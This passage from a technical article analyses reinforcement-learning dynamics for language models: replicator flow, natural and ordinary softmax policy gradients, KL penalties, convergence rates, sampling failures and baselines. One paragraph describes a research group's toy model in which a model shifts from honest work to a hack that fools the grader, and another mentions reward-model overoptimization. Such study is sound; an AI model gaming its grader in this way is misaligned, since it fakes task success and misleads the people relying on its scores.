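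Entropy alone is therefore a poor measure of how far training has progressed. It is about the same at t = 2 and t = 16.1, but the mean score rises from 0.30 to 0.95 between them. The sources of the entropy also differ. At t = 2, about 0.56 of the 0.68 nats comes from uncertainty over whether the model will guess, and most of the rest comes from the choice between the two better methods. At t = 16.1, nearly all of it comes from the choice between those two methods.

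Yu, Li and Wu (2026) propose a split of this kind for RLVR in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, sorting a model's uncertainty by whether its answer was right. They trained language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six methods and found that the level of entropy did not predict which model reasoned best. One method drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The smaller model trained with this method still solved 61.0% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, up from 48.6% before training, but the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers was right fell from 92.8% to 85.6%.

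They also tested the covariance formula, using the measured changes in the logits in place of the scores. It correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved checkpoints, with a median error of about 13% in the size. The agreement is strong, though it comes from one family of models and one run per set-up. But it tests only the step from logits to entropy, which is a property of the softmax and holds for any small change. The replicator equation also requires the logits to move in proportion to the advantages.

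The evidence that logits follow advantages is weaker. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares entropy changes during training with the covariance between log-probabilities and advantages, and reports generally small rank correlations. It suggests that this is because the theory assumes plain gradient steps, while practical training uses a different optimiser. This result is compatible with the finding that entropy follows the logits closely, because the logits of a real network do not follow the advantages in the way the flow assumes.

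The sign of the covariance can still show whether entropy rises or falls when the reward depends on probability. *No Free Lunch* (2025) considers training without any outside check, where an answer's reward is the model's own average log-probability per token. Reward and log-probability then have a strong positive correlation, so each update under the natural gradient lowers the entropy. This training has no phase in which better but rarer methods spread the distribution out, as they did in the first four units of the example.

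### The mean score rises at the rate of the variance

The mean score has an even simpler rule. Multiply the replicator equation by r_i and add up over the alternatives:

dr̄/dt = sum over i of q_i (r_i − r̄) r_i = sum over i of q_i (r_i − r̄)² = Var(r_i)

The middle step holds because the deviations from the mean, weighted by q_i, sum to zero. Harper identifies this equation as a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which R. A. Fisher stated for the mean fitness of a population. The variance also equals the squared Fisher–Rao length of the velocity dq/dt.

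In the example, the variance starts at 0.038 because nearly every answer is a guess, so nearly all the scores are the same. It grows to about 0.17 near t = 3.5, when guesses and better methods are both common, and falls to 0.0025 by t = 16.1. The mean score therefore follows an S-shaped curve. It reaches 0.93 by t = 10 and gains less than 0.07 over the next 52 units, while the probability of the exact method rises from 35% to 99%. Most of the concentration on the best alternative thus happens after t = 10, when, judging by the average reward alone, training would seem nearly finished.

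A variance cannot be negative, so the mean never falls. A share that has peaked, like the formula's in the arithmetic example or the shortcut's here, therefore never rises again. It also follows that the best alternative never loses share and the worst never gains any.

In the closed form, a constant added to every score still cancels, but multiplying every score by a positive constant c has the same effect as replacing t with ct. If a right answer earned 10 points instead of 1, the exact method would reach 99% at t = 6.2. A value of t is therefore meaningful only in combination with the scores, in products such as Δt.

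### Stopping early is the same as penalising departure from the start

The closed form also gives a short proof of the identity from Müller and colleagues that came up with mirror ascent. At time t > 0, q(t) maximises the expected score minus a KL penalty,

J(q) − (1/t) KL(q‖q(0))

To prove it, take the logarithm of the solution, writing Z(t) for its denominator:

log q_i(t) = log q_i(0) + r_i t − log Z(t)

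Now let q be any distribution at all and work out its KL divergence from q(t):

KL(q‖q(t)) = sum of q_i log q_i − sum of q_i log q_i(t) = KL(q‖q(0)) − t J(q) + log Z(t)

Dividing by t and rearranging gives

J(q) − (1/t) KL(q‖q(0)) = (1/t) log Z(t) − (1/t) KL(q‖q(t))

The left-hand side is the penalised objective. On the right, q appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the right-hand side has its unique maximum at q = q(t).

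Optimisation theorists call the curve of these maximisers the central path. In the example, t = 5 gives a penalty strength of 0.2. The penalised objective is then 0.149 for a model that stays at the starting distribution, 0.301 for one that always uses the shortcut and 0.404 for q(5). It is only 0.079 for a model that always uses the exact method. Moving all the probability to an alternative that starts at 1% produces a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and the resulting penalty is larger than the improvement in score.

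So stopping the flow at time t gives the same model as fully optimising a penalised objective with penalty strength λ = 1/t. Following the Fisher–Rao gradient of the penalised objective also keeps the distribution on the same curve. At time t, it is at the point the unpenalised flow reaches at time (1 − exp(−λt))/λ, so it slows down and converges to the point the unpenalised flow reaches at time 1/λ.

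Much of this carries over to other geometries. *Hessian Riemannian gradient flows in convex programming* (2018) proves the identity for linear objectives under a class of metrics, each with its own divergence in place of KL. As with mirror ascent, finite steps of the corresponding penalised update land exactly on the curve, at the time equal to the sum of the step sizes so far. So if a schedule shrinks the step size during training and the step sizes add up to a finite total T, the updates never get past q(T).

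Experiments with language models partly support the equivalence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a model was trained on scores from a learned reward model, while a second, "gold" reward model stood in for what people really want. The gold score depended only on the trained model's KL divergence from its start, regardless of the penalty's strength. The penalty's effect was "akin to early stopping", as expected if penalised and unpenalised runs move along the same curve. The paper cautions that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

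A second test uses the fact that times along the flow add. Running the flow for a time 1/λ, then for another 1/λ from the endpoint, gives the same result as running it for 2/λ. Optimising k times with penalty strength λ, each time measuring departure from the latest model, should therefore equal optimising once with strength λ/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this equivalence and tests it. The equivalence holds for the reward model's scores, but the true reward was significantly higher with repeated restarts than with a single weaker penalty. If both procedures had ended at the same distribution, their true rewards would also have matched, so at least one must have left the curve. The paper looks for the explanation in the optimisation dynamics, which the identity leaves out.

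### The rate of convergence

The central-path identity gives a first guarantee on the expected score. Since q(t) maximises the penalised objective, it does at least as well on it as the best vertex, whose KL divergence from the start is log(1/q_1(0)). Dropping the penalty on q(t) itself then gives

r_max − J(q(t)) ≤ log(1/q_1(0)) / t

This bound is loose. At t = 62 in the example, it allows a shortfall of 0.074, but the true shortfall is 0.001. The bound is useful because it does not depend on the gap Δ. Two alternatives whose scores differ by 0.0001 may take a very long time to separate, but putting probability on the worse one instead of the better one lowers the expected score by at most 0.0001. The expected score can therefore be nearly optimal long before the probability has concentrated.

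Concentration itself does depend on Δ, and exponentially. Let alternative 1 be the only one with the best score. By the ratio law, the odds against it are

(1 − q_1(t))/q_1(t) = sum over j ≠ 1 of (q_j(0)/q_1(0)) exp(−(r_1 − r_j) t)

Every gap r_1 − r_j is at least Δ, so the odds at time t are at most the starting odds times exp(−Δt). In the example, the odds against the exact method are 5 exp(−0.1t) + 94 exp(−0.9t). The second term, which comes from the guess, soon becomes negligible, and the odds then halve about every seven units of time.

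Müller and colleagues prove a much more general result that allows extra linear constraints on the probabilities, which cut the simplex down to a smaller polytope. Such constraints arise in decision problems with several steps, where each choice affects which situations come up later. Their Δ is the smallest loss in expected score, per unit of probability moved, along any edge that leaves the optimum. On the full simplex, it is the gap between the best and second-best scores. They show that the shortfall in expected score and the KL divergence between the optimum and q(t) both shrink like exp(−Δt), up to a factor that grows as a power of t.

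The theorem requires a unique optimum, since tied scores need separate treatment, and every alternative must start with positive probability. The bound applies only after a time t_0, which on the simplex is 2 log(1/q_1(0))/Δ. In the example t_0 is 92, by which time the exact method already gives the optimum more than 99% of the probability. The direct calculation with the odds holds from the start, but only on the full simplex. Δ is also the best possible exponent there, as the example's 5 exp(−0.1t) illustrates.

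The exponential speed comes from the Fisher–Rao metric, not from steepest ascent in general. Müller and colleagues note that if the metric divides by a higher power of q_i, between 1 and 2, the guaranteed convergence rate is only a power of 1/t, and at power 2 it is 1/t. Power 2 gives the rule with weights q_i², under which a poor alternative's share shrinks at a rate proportional to its square, so the last few per cent take far longer to disappear.

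A language model has a separate distribution for each prompt, and so a separate gap. Montúfar and colleagues show that the slowest prompt sets the long-run rate at which the overall expected score converges. If prompt a has frequency p_a, weight w_a in the metric and gap Δ_a, the rate is the smallest value of (p_a/w_a) Δ_a over all the prompts. Kakade's choice, which sets each weight equal to the prompt's frequency, gives the fastest convergence when the gaps are of similar size and the weights must sum to 1. Under Kakade's weights, probability concentrates faster on prompts with larger gaps. Suppose two prompts each have two alternatives that start at 50%, and the gap is 0.5 on the first prompt and 0.01 on the second. At t = 20, the better alternative has a probability of 99.995% on the first prompt and 55% on the second.

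## Ordinary gradient ascent on the logits

The exponential solution describes logits that rise at the rate of their own scores. Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train a model on rewards, follow a different rule: they change the model's parameters along the gradient of the expected score J. If the parameters are the logits themselves, this gradient is the vector F r from the natural-gradient calculation, and

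dφ_i/dt = q_i (r_i − r̄)

Putting these rates into the same chain rule as before gives the motion of the probabilities:

dq_i/dt = sum over j of q_i (δ_ij − q_j) q_j (r_j − r̄) = q_i [q_i (r_i − r̄) − sum over j of q_j² (r_j − r̄)]

Ahmadi and colleagues call this dynamic cubic, since up to three probabilities multiply each advantage. The sum in the bracket is the same for every alternative, so it drops out of the ratio law:

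d/dt log(q_i/q_j) = q_i (r_i − r̄) − q_j (r_j − r̄)

Under the replicator equation, the right-hand side was the constant r_i − r_j. Here it depends on the whole current distribution, so the ratio of two probabilities no longer evolves independently of the other alternatives.

The ordinary gradient adds a factor q_i in front of the advantage because the model gets feedback on an alternative only when it produces it. If it produces an alternative once in a hundred attempts, that alternative's logit moves a hundredth as fast as its advantage alone would suggest. Infrequent feedback doesn't fully explain the difference from the replicator equation, because Cross's rule also reinforces only what the learner tries, and its average motion is the replicator equation. The ordinary gradient also changes a small probability much less with each success. Under Cross's rule with α = 0.1, one success takes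 an alternative from 1% to 10.9%, because the reward adds to the probability itself. A gradient step of the same size adds about 0.1 to the logit, which takes the alternative from 1% to about 1.1%.

When there are only two alternatives, with scores that differ by Δ and probability q on the better one, the cubic flow reduces to dq/dt = 2Δ q²(1 − q)², compared with Δ q(1 − q) for the replicator. The ordinary gradient is half as fast as the replicator at q = 0.5 and about fifty times slower at q = 0.01. The better alternative still gains probability at every moment, though this may not hold for the best of three alternatives.

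### How the best alternative can lose probability

In the earlier example, the exact method, the shortcut and the guess score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If their probabilities are 2%, 70% and 28%, the mean score is 0.02 × 1.0 + 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.678.

| | Exact method | Shortcut | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, r_i − r̄ | +0.322 | +0.222 | −0.578 |
| q_i (r_i − r̄) | +0.0064 | +0.1554 | −0.1618 |
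| q_i² (r_i − r̄) | +0.0001 | +0.1088 | −0.0453 |
| dq_i/dt, replicator equation | +0.0064 | +0.1554 | −0.1618 |
| dq_i/dt, ordinary gradient | −0.0011 | +0.0643 | −0.0631 |

The third row adds up to 0.0636, so the exact method's rate under the ordinary gradient is 0.02 × (0.0064 − 0.0636), or about −0.0011. The exact method loses probability even though it has the highest score and the largest advantage, and its logit is rising. The shortcut's logit rises 24 times as fast because the model uses the shortcut 35 times as often, and this makes the softmax denominator grow proportionally faster than the exact method's numerator.

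The expected score still increases, at a rate of 0.050. When we measure steps by straight-line distance in the logits, the fastest way to raise the expected score is to move probability from the guess to the shortcut, and the exact method loses a little probability in the process. Under the replicator equation, the best alternative never loses probability.

### A good start and a bad one

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, ran gradient ascent with these three scores and a step size of 0.4. Their "bad" starting point is the example from the previous section, with 1% on the exact method, 5% on the shortcut and 94% on the guess. Their "good" starting point swaps the first two percentages. The exact method reached about 97% within 100 steps from the good start, whereas gradient ascent from the bad start needed more than 7,000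 steps to move away from the shortcut.

Mei and colleagues describe the best alternative's probability in the bad run as initially decreasing. Recomputing the run gives a slightly different picture. With t equal to the number of steps times 0.4, the values are:

| t (rounded) | Exact method | Shortcut | Guess | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 94.0% | 0.149 |
| 15 | 3.0% | 50% | 47% | 0.53 |
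| 100 | 0.7% | 98.5% | 0.8% | 0.894 |
| 790 | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.900 |
| 2,000 | 0.6% | 99.3% | under 0.1% | 0.900 |
| 3,040 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.949 |
| 3,560 | 99.0% | 1.0% | under 0.1% | 0.999 |

The exact method's share first triples, while both better methods take probability from the guess. Its share then falls by almost nine tenths, reaching a minimum of 0.38% after about 2,000 steps, and equals the shortcut's only after about 7,600 steps. Under the replicator equation, the two shares become equal at t = 16.

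The plateau ends abruptly. The exact method stays below 5% until about t = 2,920, then goes from 5% to 50% in about 120 units. For most of the run, neither the average reward nor a sample of the model's answers indicates that more training would improve the model.

No single change of learning rate can make the ordinary gradient match the replicator flow, because how much slower it is depends on the starting point. From the good start, the exact method reaches 99% at t = 30 under the replicator equation and at about t = 112 under the ordinary gradient, nearly four times as long. From the bad start, the times are 62 and 3,560, a factor of 57.

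Mei and colleagues also identify a region from which the best of three alternatives can only gain. It consists of the points where q_1/q_3 is at least (r_2 − r_3)/(2(r_1 − r_2)), which is 4 in the example. Close to the shortcut corner, the exact method's advantage is about 0.1 and the shortcut's is about 0.8 q_3 − 0.1 q_1. The exact method gains when 0.1 q_1 exceeds the shortcut's advantage, which happens when q_1 is more than four times q_3. So while the model still guesses fairly often, the shortcut keeps growing by displacing guesses, and the exact method starts to gain only when guesses are nearly gone. In the recomputed run, the ratio reaches 4 at the turning point, t = 790.

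Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes what it learns, uses the same flow as a toy model of reward hacking. Honest work earns an average reward of 0.8 because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while a hack that fools the grader always earns 1. If hacking is rare enough at the start, the model learns honest work first, then shifts to the hack with more training. Geodesic offers the toy model as an aid to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way.

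### The exact path

The cubic flow has no closed form like the exponential solution, but it does have an exact description that is nearly as simple. Let x_i = exp(−φ_i), and let Z be the softmax denominator, so that q_i = 1/(x_i Z). Then

dx_i/dt = −x_i q_i (r_i − r̄) = −(r_i − r̄)/Z

The mean score cancels in the difference between two of these quantities. If a clock s runs at the rate 1/Z, every difference changes at a constant rate:

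x_i − x_j = (its starting value) − (r_i − r_j) s

The logit rates q_i (r_i − r̄) sum to zero, so the sum of the logits and the product of the x_i stay constant. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, uses the same conservation law for the sampled version of the algorithm, where it also holds exactly. For any given s, the differences and the product determine all the x_i.

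For the bad start, we can set each logit to log q_i, which makes x_i = 1/q_i. The exact method then begins at x = 100 and the shortcut at x = 20. This difference of 80 shrinks by 0.1 per unit of s, so the two values are equal at s = 800. Converting s back to t by integrating Z numerically gives t of about 3,040.

The same description shows that when the best score is unique, the flow converges to the best vertex from any starting point inside the simplex, as it does under the replicator equation. The clock s grows without bound, because if it approached a finite limit, the x_i would stay within fixed bounds, so Z would too, and s would have to increase past that limit. As s grows, the gap x_j − x_1 grows without bound for each worse alternative j. Since the product of the x_i is fixed, x_1 must go to zero, and so must the ratio q_j/q_1 = x_1/x_j.

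Barzdukas and colleagues prove this result in a form that also allows tied best scores, and they tested the selection it predicts in a language model. They fine-tuned a model with one billion parameters to answer under one of two names, with roughly equal probability. As "Alice" it answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers on A questions only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were the same. This is good evidence for the endpoint the two flows share, but it doesn't show which one the model followed, because from even odds between two alternatives both predict a direct path to Alice.

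### How long the plateau lasts

The time needed to overcome a bad start grows with the logarithm of the handicap under the replicator equation, but much faster under the ordinary gradient. If the exact method starts at 0.5% instead of 1%, and the guess gets the other 0.5%, the crossing moves from t = 16 to t = 23 under the replicator equation and from about t = 3,040 to about t = 17,800 under the ordinary gradient.

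Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, prove a general version. If the best of K alternatives starts at a small probability x, with the others in fixed proportions to one another, ordinary gradient ascent needs at least on the order of (1/x)^(K−1) steps to get close to the optimum. For three alternatives that is 1/x², so halving an already small x roughly quadruples the time. In the proof, the best alternative's probability drops to the order of x^(K−1) while most of the probability gathers on the second best. In their simulations with 10 and 100 alternatives, where the best scores 1 and the second best 0.7, the shortfall in expected score fell quickly to 0.3 and stayed there for a long time.

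Starting from equal probabilities avoids the detour, because the best alternative then gains probability at every step, as Mei and colleagues show. Gradient ascent can still be slow when the number of alternatives, K, is large, since each starts with only 1/K of the probability. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that on some problems, gradient ascent from an even start needs at least a number of steps proportional to K to leave a suboptimal region. Under the replicator equation, the best alternative goes from 1/K to one half in a time proportional to log K when the others all trail it by the same gap in reward.

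### A slow finish

The ordinary gradient also slows down near the end, wherever it starts. With two alternatives, let ε be the probability of the worse one. When ε is small, the flow is approximately dε/dt = −2Δ ε², which gives ε ≈ 1/(2Δt). Under the replicator equation, ε would instead shrink like exp(−Δt). As the model produces the worse alternative less often, the gradient on that alternative's logit shrinks. The better one's logit hardly moves either, because its advantage over the mean has almost vanished.

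For two alternatives one can solve the flow for the time. If they start level, the log-odds L = log(q/(1 − q)) satisfy L + sinh L = Δt, where sinh L is (exp(L) − exp(−L))/2. With Δ = 0.1, the results are:

| Probability of the better alternative | Replicator equation | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | t = 46 | t = 541 |
| 99.9% | t = 69 | t = 5,064 |

Mei and colleagues prove that this slow finish is general. With a step size of 0.4 and a unique best score, the shortfall in expected score after n steps is at most 1/(c² n), where c is the lowest probability the best alternative has during the run. If all alternatives start equally likely, the bound becomes 5K²/n. They also prove a lower bound. With step sizes of at most 1 and scores between 0 and 1, the shortfall is eventually at least Δ²/(6n), so convergence is not exponential from any starting point.

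The constants make the upper bound loose. In the bad start, c is about 0.0038, and the bound guarantees a shortfall of 0.05 only after 1.4 million steps, while the actual run reaches that shortfall in about 7,600. The theorem is useful because it gives the dependence on n and shows how much can depend on c.

The exact path also gives the long-run shares. Late in the flow, x_j is close to (r_1 − r_j) s for every worse alternative j, so the probability of j is inversely proportional to the gap between its reward and the best reward. This gap is 0.9 for the guess and 0.1 for the shortcut, so the ratio of the shortcut's probability to the guess's settles at 9. The ratio law gives the same result. Near the exact-method corner, the logarithm of that ratio changes at the rate 0.9 q_3 − 0.1 q_2, which is zero when q_2 is nine times q_3. Under the replicator equation, the ratio would grow without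 limit, like exp(0.8t).

Ahmadi and colleagues derive the cubic flow in an appendix but work with the replicator equation. They say that their qualitative conclusion, that higher-scoring alternatives gain "exponentially more mass relative to lower-scoring ones", is "robust to this choice". When the best score is unique, both flows do converge to the best alternative, but the exponential growth does not carry over to the cubic flow. Under that flow, the ratio of the best alternative's probability to any other's eventually grows only in proportion to t, and the ratio between two losing alternatives approaches a constant. Along the way, the best alternative may lose most of its probability to an inferior one.

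*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) contains a similar mismatch. Its abstract gives the replicator's ratio law, in which the log-probability ratio of two outcomes changes linearly with their reward difference, and says this law holds for any optimisation algorithm. The theorem in the body, however, is the ordinary-gradient law, which has the extra factors of probability. The two laws come from different algorithms maximising the same objective, so the ratio law does depend on the algorithm.

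The difference affects their argument too. They reason that once one outcome has the largest product of probability and advantage, feedback drives its probability irreversibly towards 1, and nothing in the objective can restore the balance. In the bad start, the shortcut has the larger product, 0.038 against 0.0085 for the exact method, and its probability climbs above 99%. But as it climbs, the mean score approaches 0.9, the shortcut's advantage disappears and then turns negative, and the exact method takes over. When scores are unequal, an early lead therefore determines which outcome dominates for a long time, but not which one dominates in the end.

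### Problems with many states

So far the model makes a single choice. In many reinforcement-learning problems it passes through a series of states, makes a choice in each, and gets rewards that depend on later choices as well. A discount factor γ below 1 makes a reward k steps ahead count for γ^k of its value, which gives an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Mei and colleagues extend their 1/n bounds to this setting, again with a constant that depends on the lowest probability the optimal choices ever reach.

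Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show how bad that constant can be. They construct a problem with N states and at most three actions in each. Exact gradient ascent from a uniform policy, with step size η, then needs at least

(c_1/η) × N^(2^(c_2/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, where c_1 and c_2 are fixed positive constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with the horizon.

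The construction is a chain of states in which the policy must learn the right action in early states before it can do so in later ones. Until the policy is nearly right in one state, the gradient in a later state favours the wrong action and lowers the probability of the right one. By the time the gradient starts to favour the right action, that action is even less likely than in the bad start above. Roughly, each state takes at least the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places earlier, so the learning time grows double exponentially along the chain.

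The theorem assumes a long horizon, with γ above 0.96, and a very large number of states, with N at least a constant times (1 − γ)^−6. At γ = 0.96, that minimum is already 244 million times the constant. The theorem therefore gives no exponential lower bound for the single-choice model, where the delay is a power of 1/x. Natural-gradient methods avoid the exponential delay. Li and colleagues cite a bound for them that grows only polynomially with the horizon and does not depend on the number of states.

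### Recovering the replicator flow

One discrete step of the replicator equation would take each q_i to q_i (1 + η(r_i − r̄)). Hennes and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient update is a single gradient step on the logits towards that target, in the direction that most quickly reduces the KL divergence from it. This step generally stops far short of the target, and it falls furthest short for rare alternatives.

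This suggests taking more steps towards the same target before choosing a new one. Wang and colleagues analyse a method that draws samples from the current model, weights them by reward, and takes S gradient steps on them before drawing again. This is ordinary gradient ascent when S = 1, and as S grows the model approaches q_i r_i/r̄, the distribution given by the discrete replicator step from biology. From the bad start, one complete replicator step takes the exact method from 1% to 6.7%, while one ordinary gradient step of size 0.4 takes it to 1.02%.

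Wang and colleagues prove that when S is of order 1/x, the method reaches any fixed accuracy below half the gap between the top two scores within O((1/x) log(1/x)) gradient steps, even with many alternatives. This is surprising for practitioners, who usually try to keep training samples as fresh as possible. The proof assumes positive scores and unlimited samples, and they leave open how much of the result carries over to realistic training. Reusing samples also does not improve the final convergence rate, since the shortfall still shrinks like 1/n for every fixed S.

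Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD), the algorithm that Hennes and colleagues propose, changes the update itself. An ordinary policy gradient moves the network's parameters θ along

sum over i of (r_i − r̄) ∇q_i

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. NeuRD replaces the probability by its logit:

sum over i of (r_i − r̄) ∇φ_i

If each alternative has its own logit, the second rule gives dφ_i/dt = r_i − r̄, which produces the replicator equation because the softmax cancels the shared r̄. In a deeper network, NeuRD amounts to a natural gradient at the softmax layer and an ordinary gradient below it, so it avoids inverting the Fisher matrix of the whole network, which would take a lot of computation.

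Hennes and colleagues developed NeuRD for games, where an action that looks useless now may become the best one when the opponent changes strategy. Their simplest test is matching pennies, in which the learner wins a round by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. When Hennes and colleagues added a third action that always loses, the ordinary gradient's regret, the amount by which its total reward falls short of the best fixed choice, grew in proportion to the length of the game. The regret of the replicator-type update stayed constant. By the time the opponent switched, the ordinary gradient had made tails rare, so the logit for tails could rise only slowly. The third action made this worse, as the guess does in the bad start.

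They also trained small neural networks on two simplified forms of poker and on the bidding game Goofspiel. In all three games, NeuRD approached an equilibrium faster than the ordinary policy gradient did and ended closer to equilibrium.

NeuRD also has drawbacks. Its logits can grow without bound, so Hennes and colleagues stop updating a logit once it passes a set threshold. Its updates can also become very large when a model learns from samples, because an estimate based on one sampled alternative has to divide by the probability of drawing it. Morrill and colleagues point out that this division cancels the factor q_i in the ordinary gradient, but NeuRD has already removed that factor. When the model draws an alternative with a probability of one in a thousand, the update is therefore a thousand times that alternative's advantage.

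## Updates computed from finite samples

Both the replicator flow and the ordinary gradient flow use exact scores, while real training uses only the scores of the answers it samples. In the simplest case, each update uses one sampled answer.

The natural gradient raises each logit φ_i by η r_i. If training draws alternative a, it learns only r_a. The usual remedy, importance weighting, divides that score by the probability of drawing it:

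φ_a ← φ_a + η r_a / q_a, with every other logit unchanged

Alternative i is sampled with probability q_i, and its logit then changes by η r_i / q_i. The average change in its logit is therefore q_i × η r_i / q_i = η r_i, which matches the natural gradient update. If η/q_i is well below 1 for every alternative, the average change in q_i is about η q_i (r_i − r̄), as in the replicator equation.

A single update can be far from this average, especially when some alternatives are rare. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) show in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that the mean squared length of the update is η² times the sum of r_i²/q_i, which grows without limit as any probability q_i approaches zero.

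### How training can settle on a worse alternative

Without the guess, the model chooses between the exact method, which scores 1.0, and the shortcut, which scores 0.9. It starts by using the exact method 1% of the time, and η is 0.1. Under the replicator equation, the two become equally common at t = 46, or after about 460 steps, and the exact method reaches 99% at t = 92.

With sampling, the first draw is almost certainly the shortcut. That draw raises the shortcut's logit by 0.1 × 0.9/0.99, or about 0.09, even though the shortcut is the worse of the two. The chance that the exact method never comes up at all can be bounded as follows:

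1. Suppose the first n draws are all the shortcut. Each adds at least 0.9η to its logit, and the exact method's logit stays where it was. The odds of drawing the exact method next are then at most (1/99) exp(−0.9ηn), so they shrink exponentially.
2. If those odds are x, the next draw is the shortcut with probability 1/(1 + x), which is at least exp(−x).
3. The chance that every draw is the shortcut is the infinite product of these probabilities. It is at least exp(−S), where S is the sum of (1/99) exp(−0.9ηn) over n = 0, 1, 2, and so on.
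4. S is a geometric series with the finite sum (1/99)/(1 − exp(−0.9η)), so the product is positive. For η = 0.1, S is 0.117 and the product is at least 0.889.

So in about 89% of runs the model never tries the exact method again. Computing the product directly for other cases gives:

| Step size η | Exact method starts at 50% | Exact method starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.12% | 89% |
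| 0.01 | under 10⁻²⁸ | 33% |

These are the chances that a run never draws the exact method. The chance that it settles permanently on the shortcut is higher, because a run can also do so after drawing the exact method a few times.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues proved in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) that this can happen with two alternatives. Mei and colleagues extended the result in 2021 to any number of alternatives with positive scores. With any constant step size, every alternative, including the worst, has a positive chance of ending up with all the probability. Drawing a fixed number of samples per update does not solve the problem. With 16 draws per update, the 89% in the example becomes 0.89^16, or about 16%.

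At every step, the expected log-odds of the exact method still rise by 0.1η, as in the replicator equation, but this rise comes from a few runs with very large jumps. If the exact method is sampled when its probability is 1%, its log-odds jump by 0.1/0.01 = 10, which takes it from 1% to 99.6% in one update. The longer the shortcut's streak lasts, the rarer and larger this jump becomes. Most runs move towards the shortcut, and almost none follow the average.

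Chung and colleagues observed the failure in a small experiment with two alternatives, whose rewards were 1 and 0. They added 1 to both rewards, so that even the worse alternative gained probability when drawn. They then did 100 runs of 200 updates at each of three step sizes. The worse alternative won out in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

### The committal rate

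Whether a method can get stuck depends on how quickly it commits to an alternative that is drawn repeatedly. Mei and colleagues measure this by supposing that training draws the same alternative a every time. The committal rate is the largest α for which 1 − q_a shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^α over n updates. The sampled natural gradient has an infinite committal rate because 1 − q_a shrinks exponentially.

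The critical committal rate is 1. If the chance of drawing something else at update n is x_n, the chance of never doing so is the product of the factors 1 − x_n, which is positive exactly when the x_n have a finite sum. The sum of 1/n^α is finite for α above 1 and infinite for α = 1. A method that is certain to reach the best alternative must therefore have a committal rate of at most 1 on every worse one.

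This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a method that never updates has a committal rate of zero and never gets stuck but also never learns.

Mei and colleagues derive from this a trade-off between certainty and speed. If a method commits to the best alternative and to at least one worse one at the same rate, and drawing the best alternative is never a setback, then the method cannot both reach the best alternative with certainty and have a chance of converging faster than 1/n. The natural gradient converges faster than the ordinary gradient when gradients are exact, but unlike the ordinary gradient, it can fail permanently with samples.

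They suggest that this is why reinforcement-learning results often depend on the random seed. They also recommend running a fast method several times and keeping the best result. If each run fails 22% of the time, five independent runs all fail about once in 2,000 attempts. Their theory assumes that drawing an alternative reveals its exact score, so it separates the harm caused by sampling alternatives from the harm caused by noisy rewards.

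### What a baseline changes

Adding a constant to every score has no effect on the replicator equation, but it matters a great deal once training uses samples. Researchers usually subtract a constant, called a baseline b:

φ_a ← φ_a + η (r_a − b) / q_a

The average change in logit i is now η (r_i − b), so the average motion of the probabilities is the same as before. A single draw, however, can now have the opposite effect:

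| Constant baseline | Drawing the exact method | Drawing the shortcut | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | makes it more likely | makes it more likely | can settle on the shortcut for good |
| Between 0.9 and 1.0 | makes it more likely | makes it less likely | settles on the exact method |
| Above 1.0 | makes it less likely | makes it less likely | never settles |

A baseline in the middle range gives both an exponential rate and certain success. It avoids the trade-off between them because it uses the exact method rather than the shortcut. But choosing this baseline requires knowing the best and second-best scores, which is most of what training is meant to find.

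The textbook reason for using a baseline is to reduce the variance of the updates. Chung and colleagues showed that this cannot be the whole explanation, because baselines that give the same variance can lead to different results. With two alternatives that score 1 and 0, and probability p on the better one, the variance is lowest at a baseline of b = 1 − p. Baselines equally far above and below this value give the same variance. But if the baseline is more than 1 below it, the model can settle on the worse alternative. If the baseline is more than 1 above it, the probability of the better alternative eventually exceeds any level short of 1, though it need not stay there.

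Their experiment with three alternatives shows the same pattern. The rewards were 1, 0.7 and 0, the step size was 0.025, and the starting logits of 0, 3 and 5 gave the best alternative a probability of about 0.6%. They ran the sampled natural gradient 15 times with each baseline. With the minimum-variance baseline, some runs ended at the second-best alternative. Some runs also failed when they lowered that baseline by 0.5, but every run reached the best alternative when they raised it by 0.5. They also proved that, on this problem, the minimum-variance baseline can fail permanently while another baseline with higher variance succeeds with probability 1.

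In practice, the baseline b is usually the mean score r̄, which makes r_a − b the advantage. In Chung and colleagues' experiment, all the runs with this baseline moved toward the best alternative, though slowly. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) explains why. When the shortcut has nearly all the probability, the mean score is close to the shortcut's score, so the shortcut's advantage is close to zero and drawing it again changes little. The other alternatives then lose probability no faster than 1/n, which is slow enough that each of them keeps being drawn. The variance is still unbounded with this baseline.

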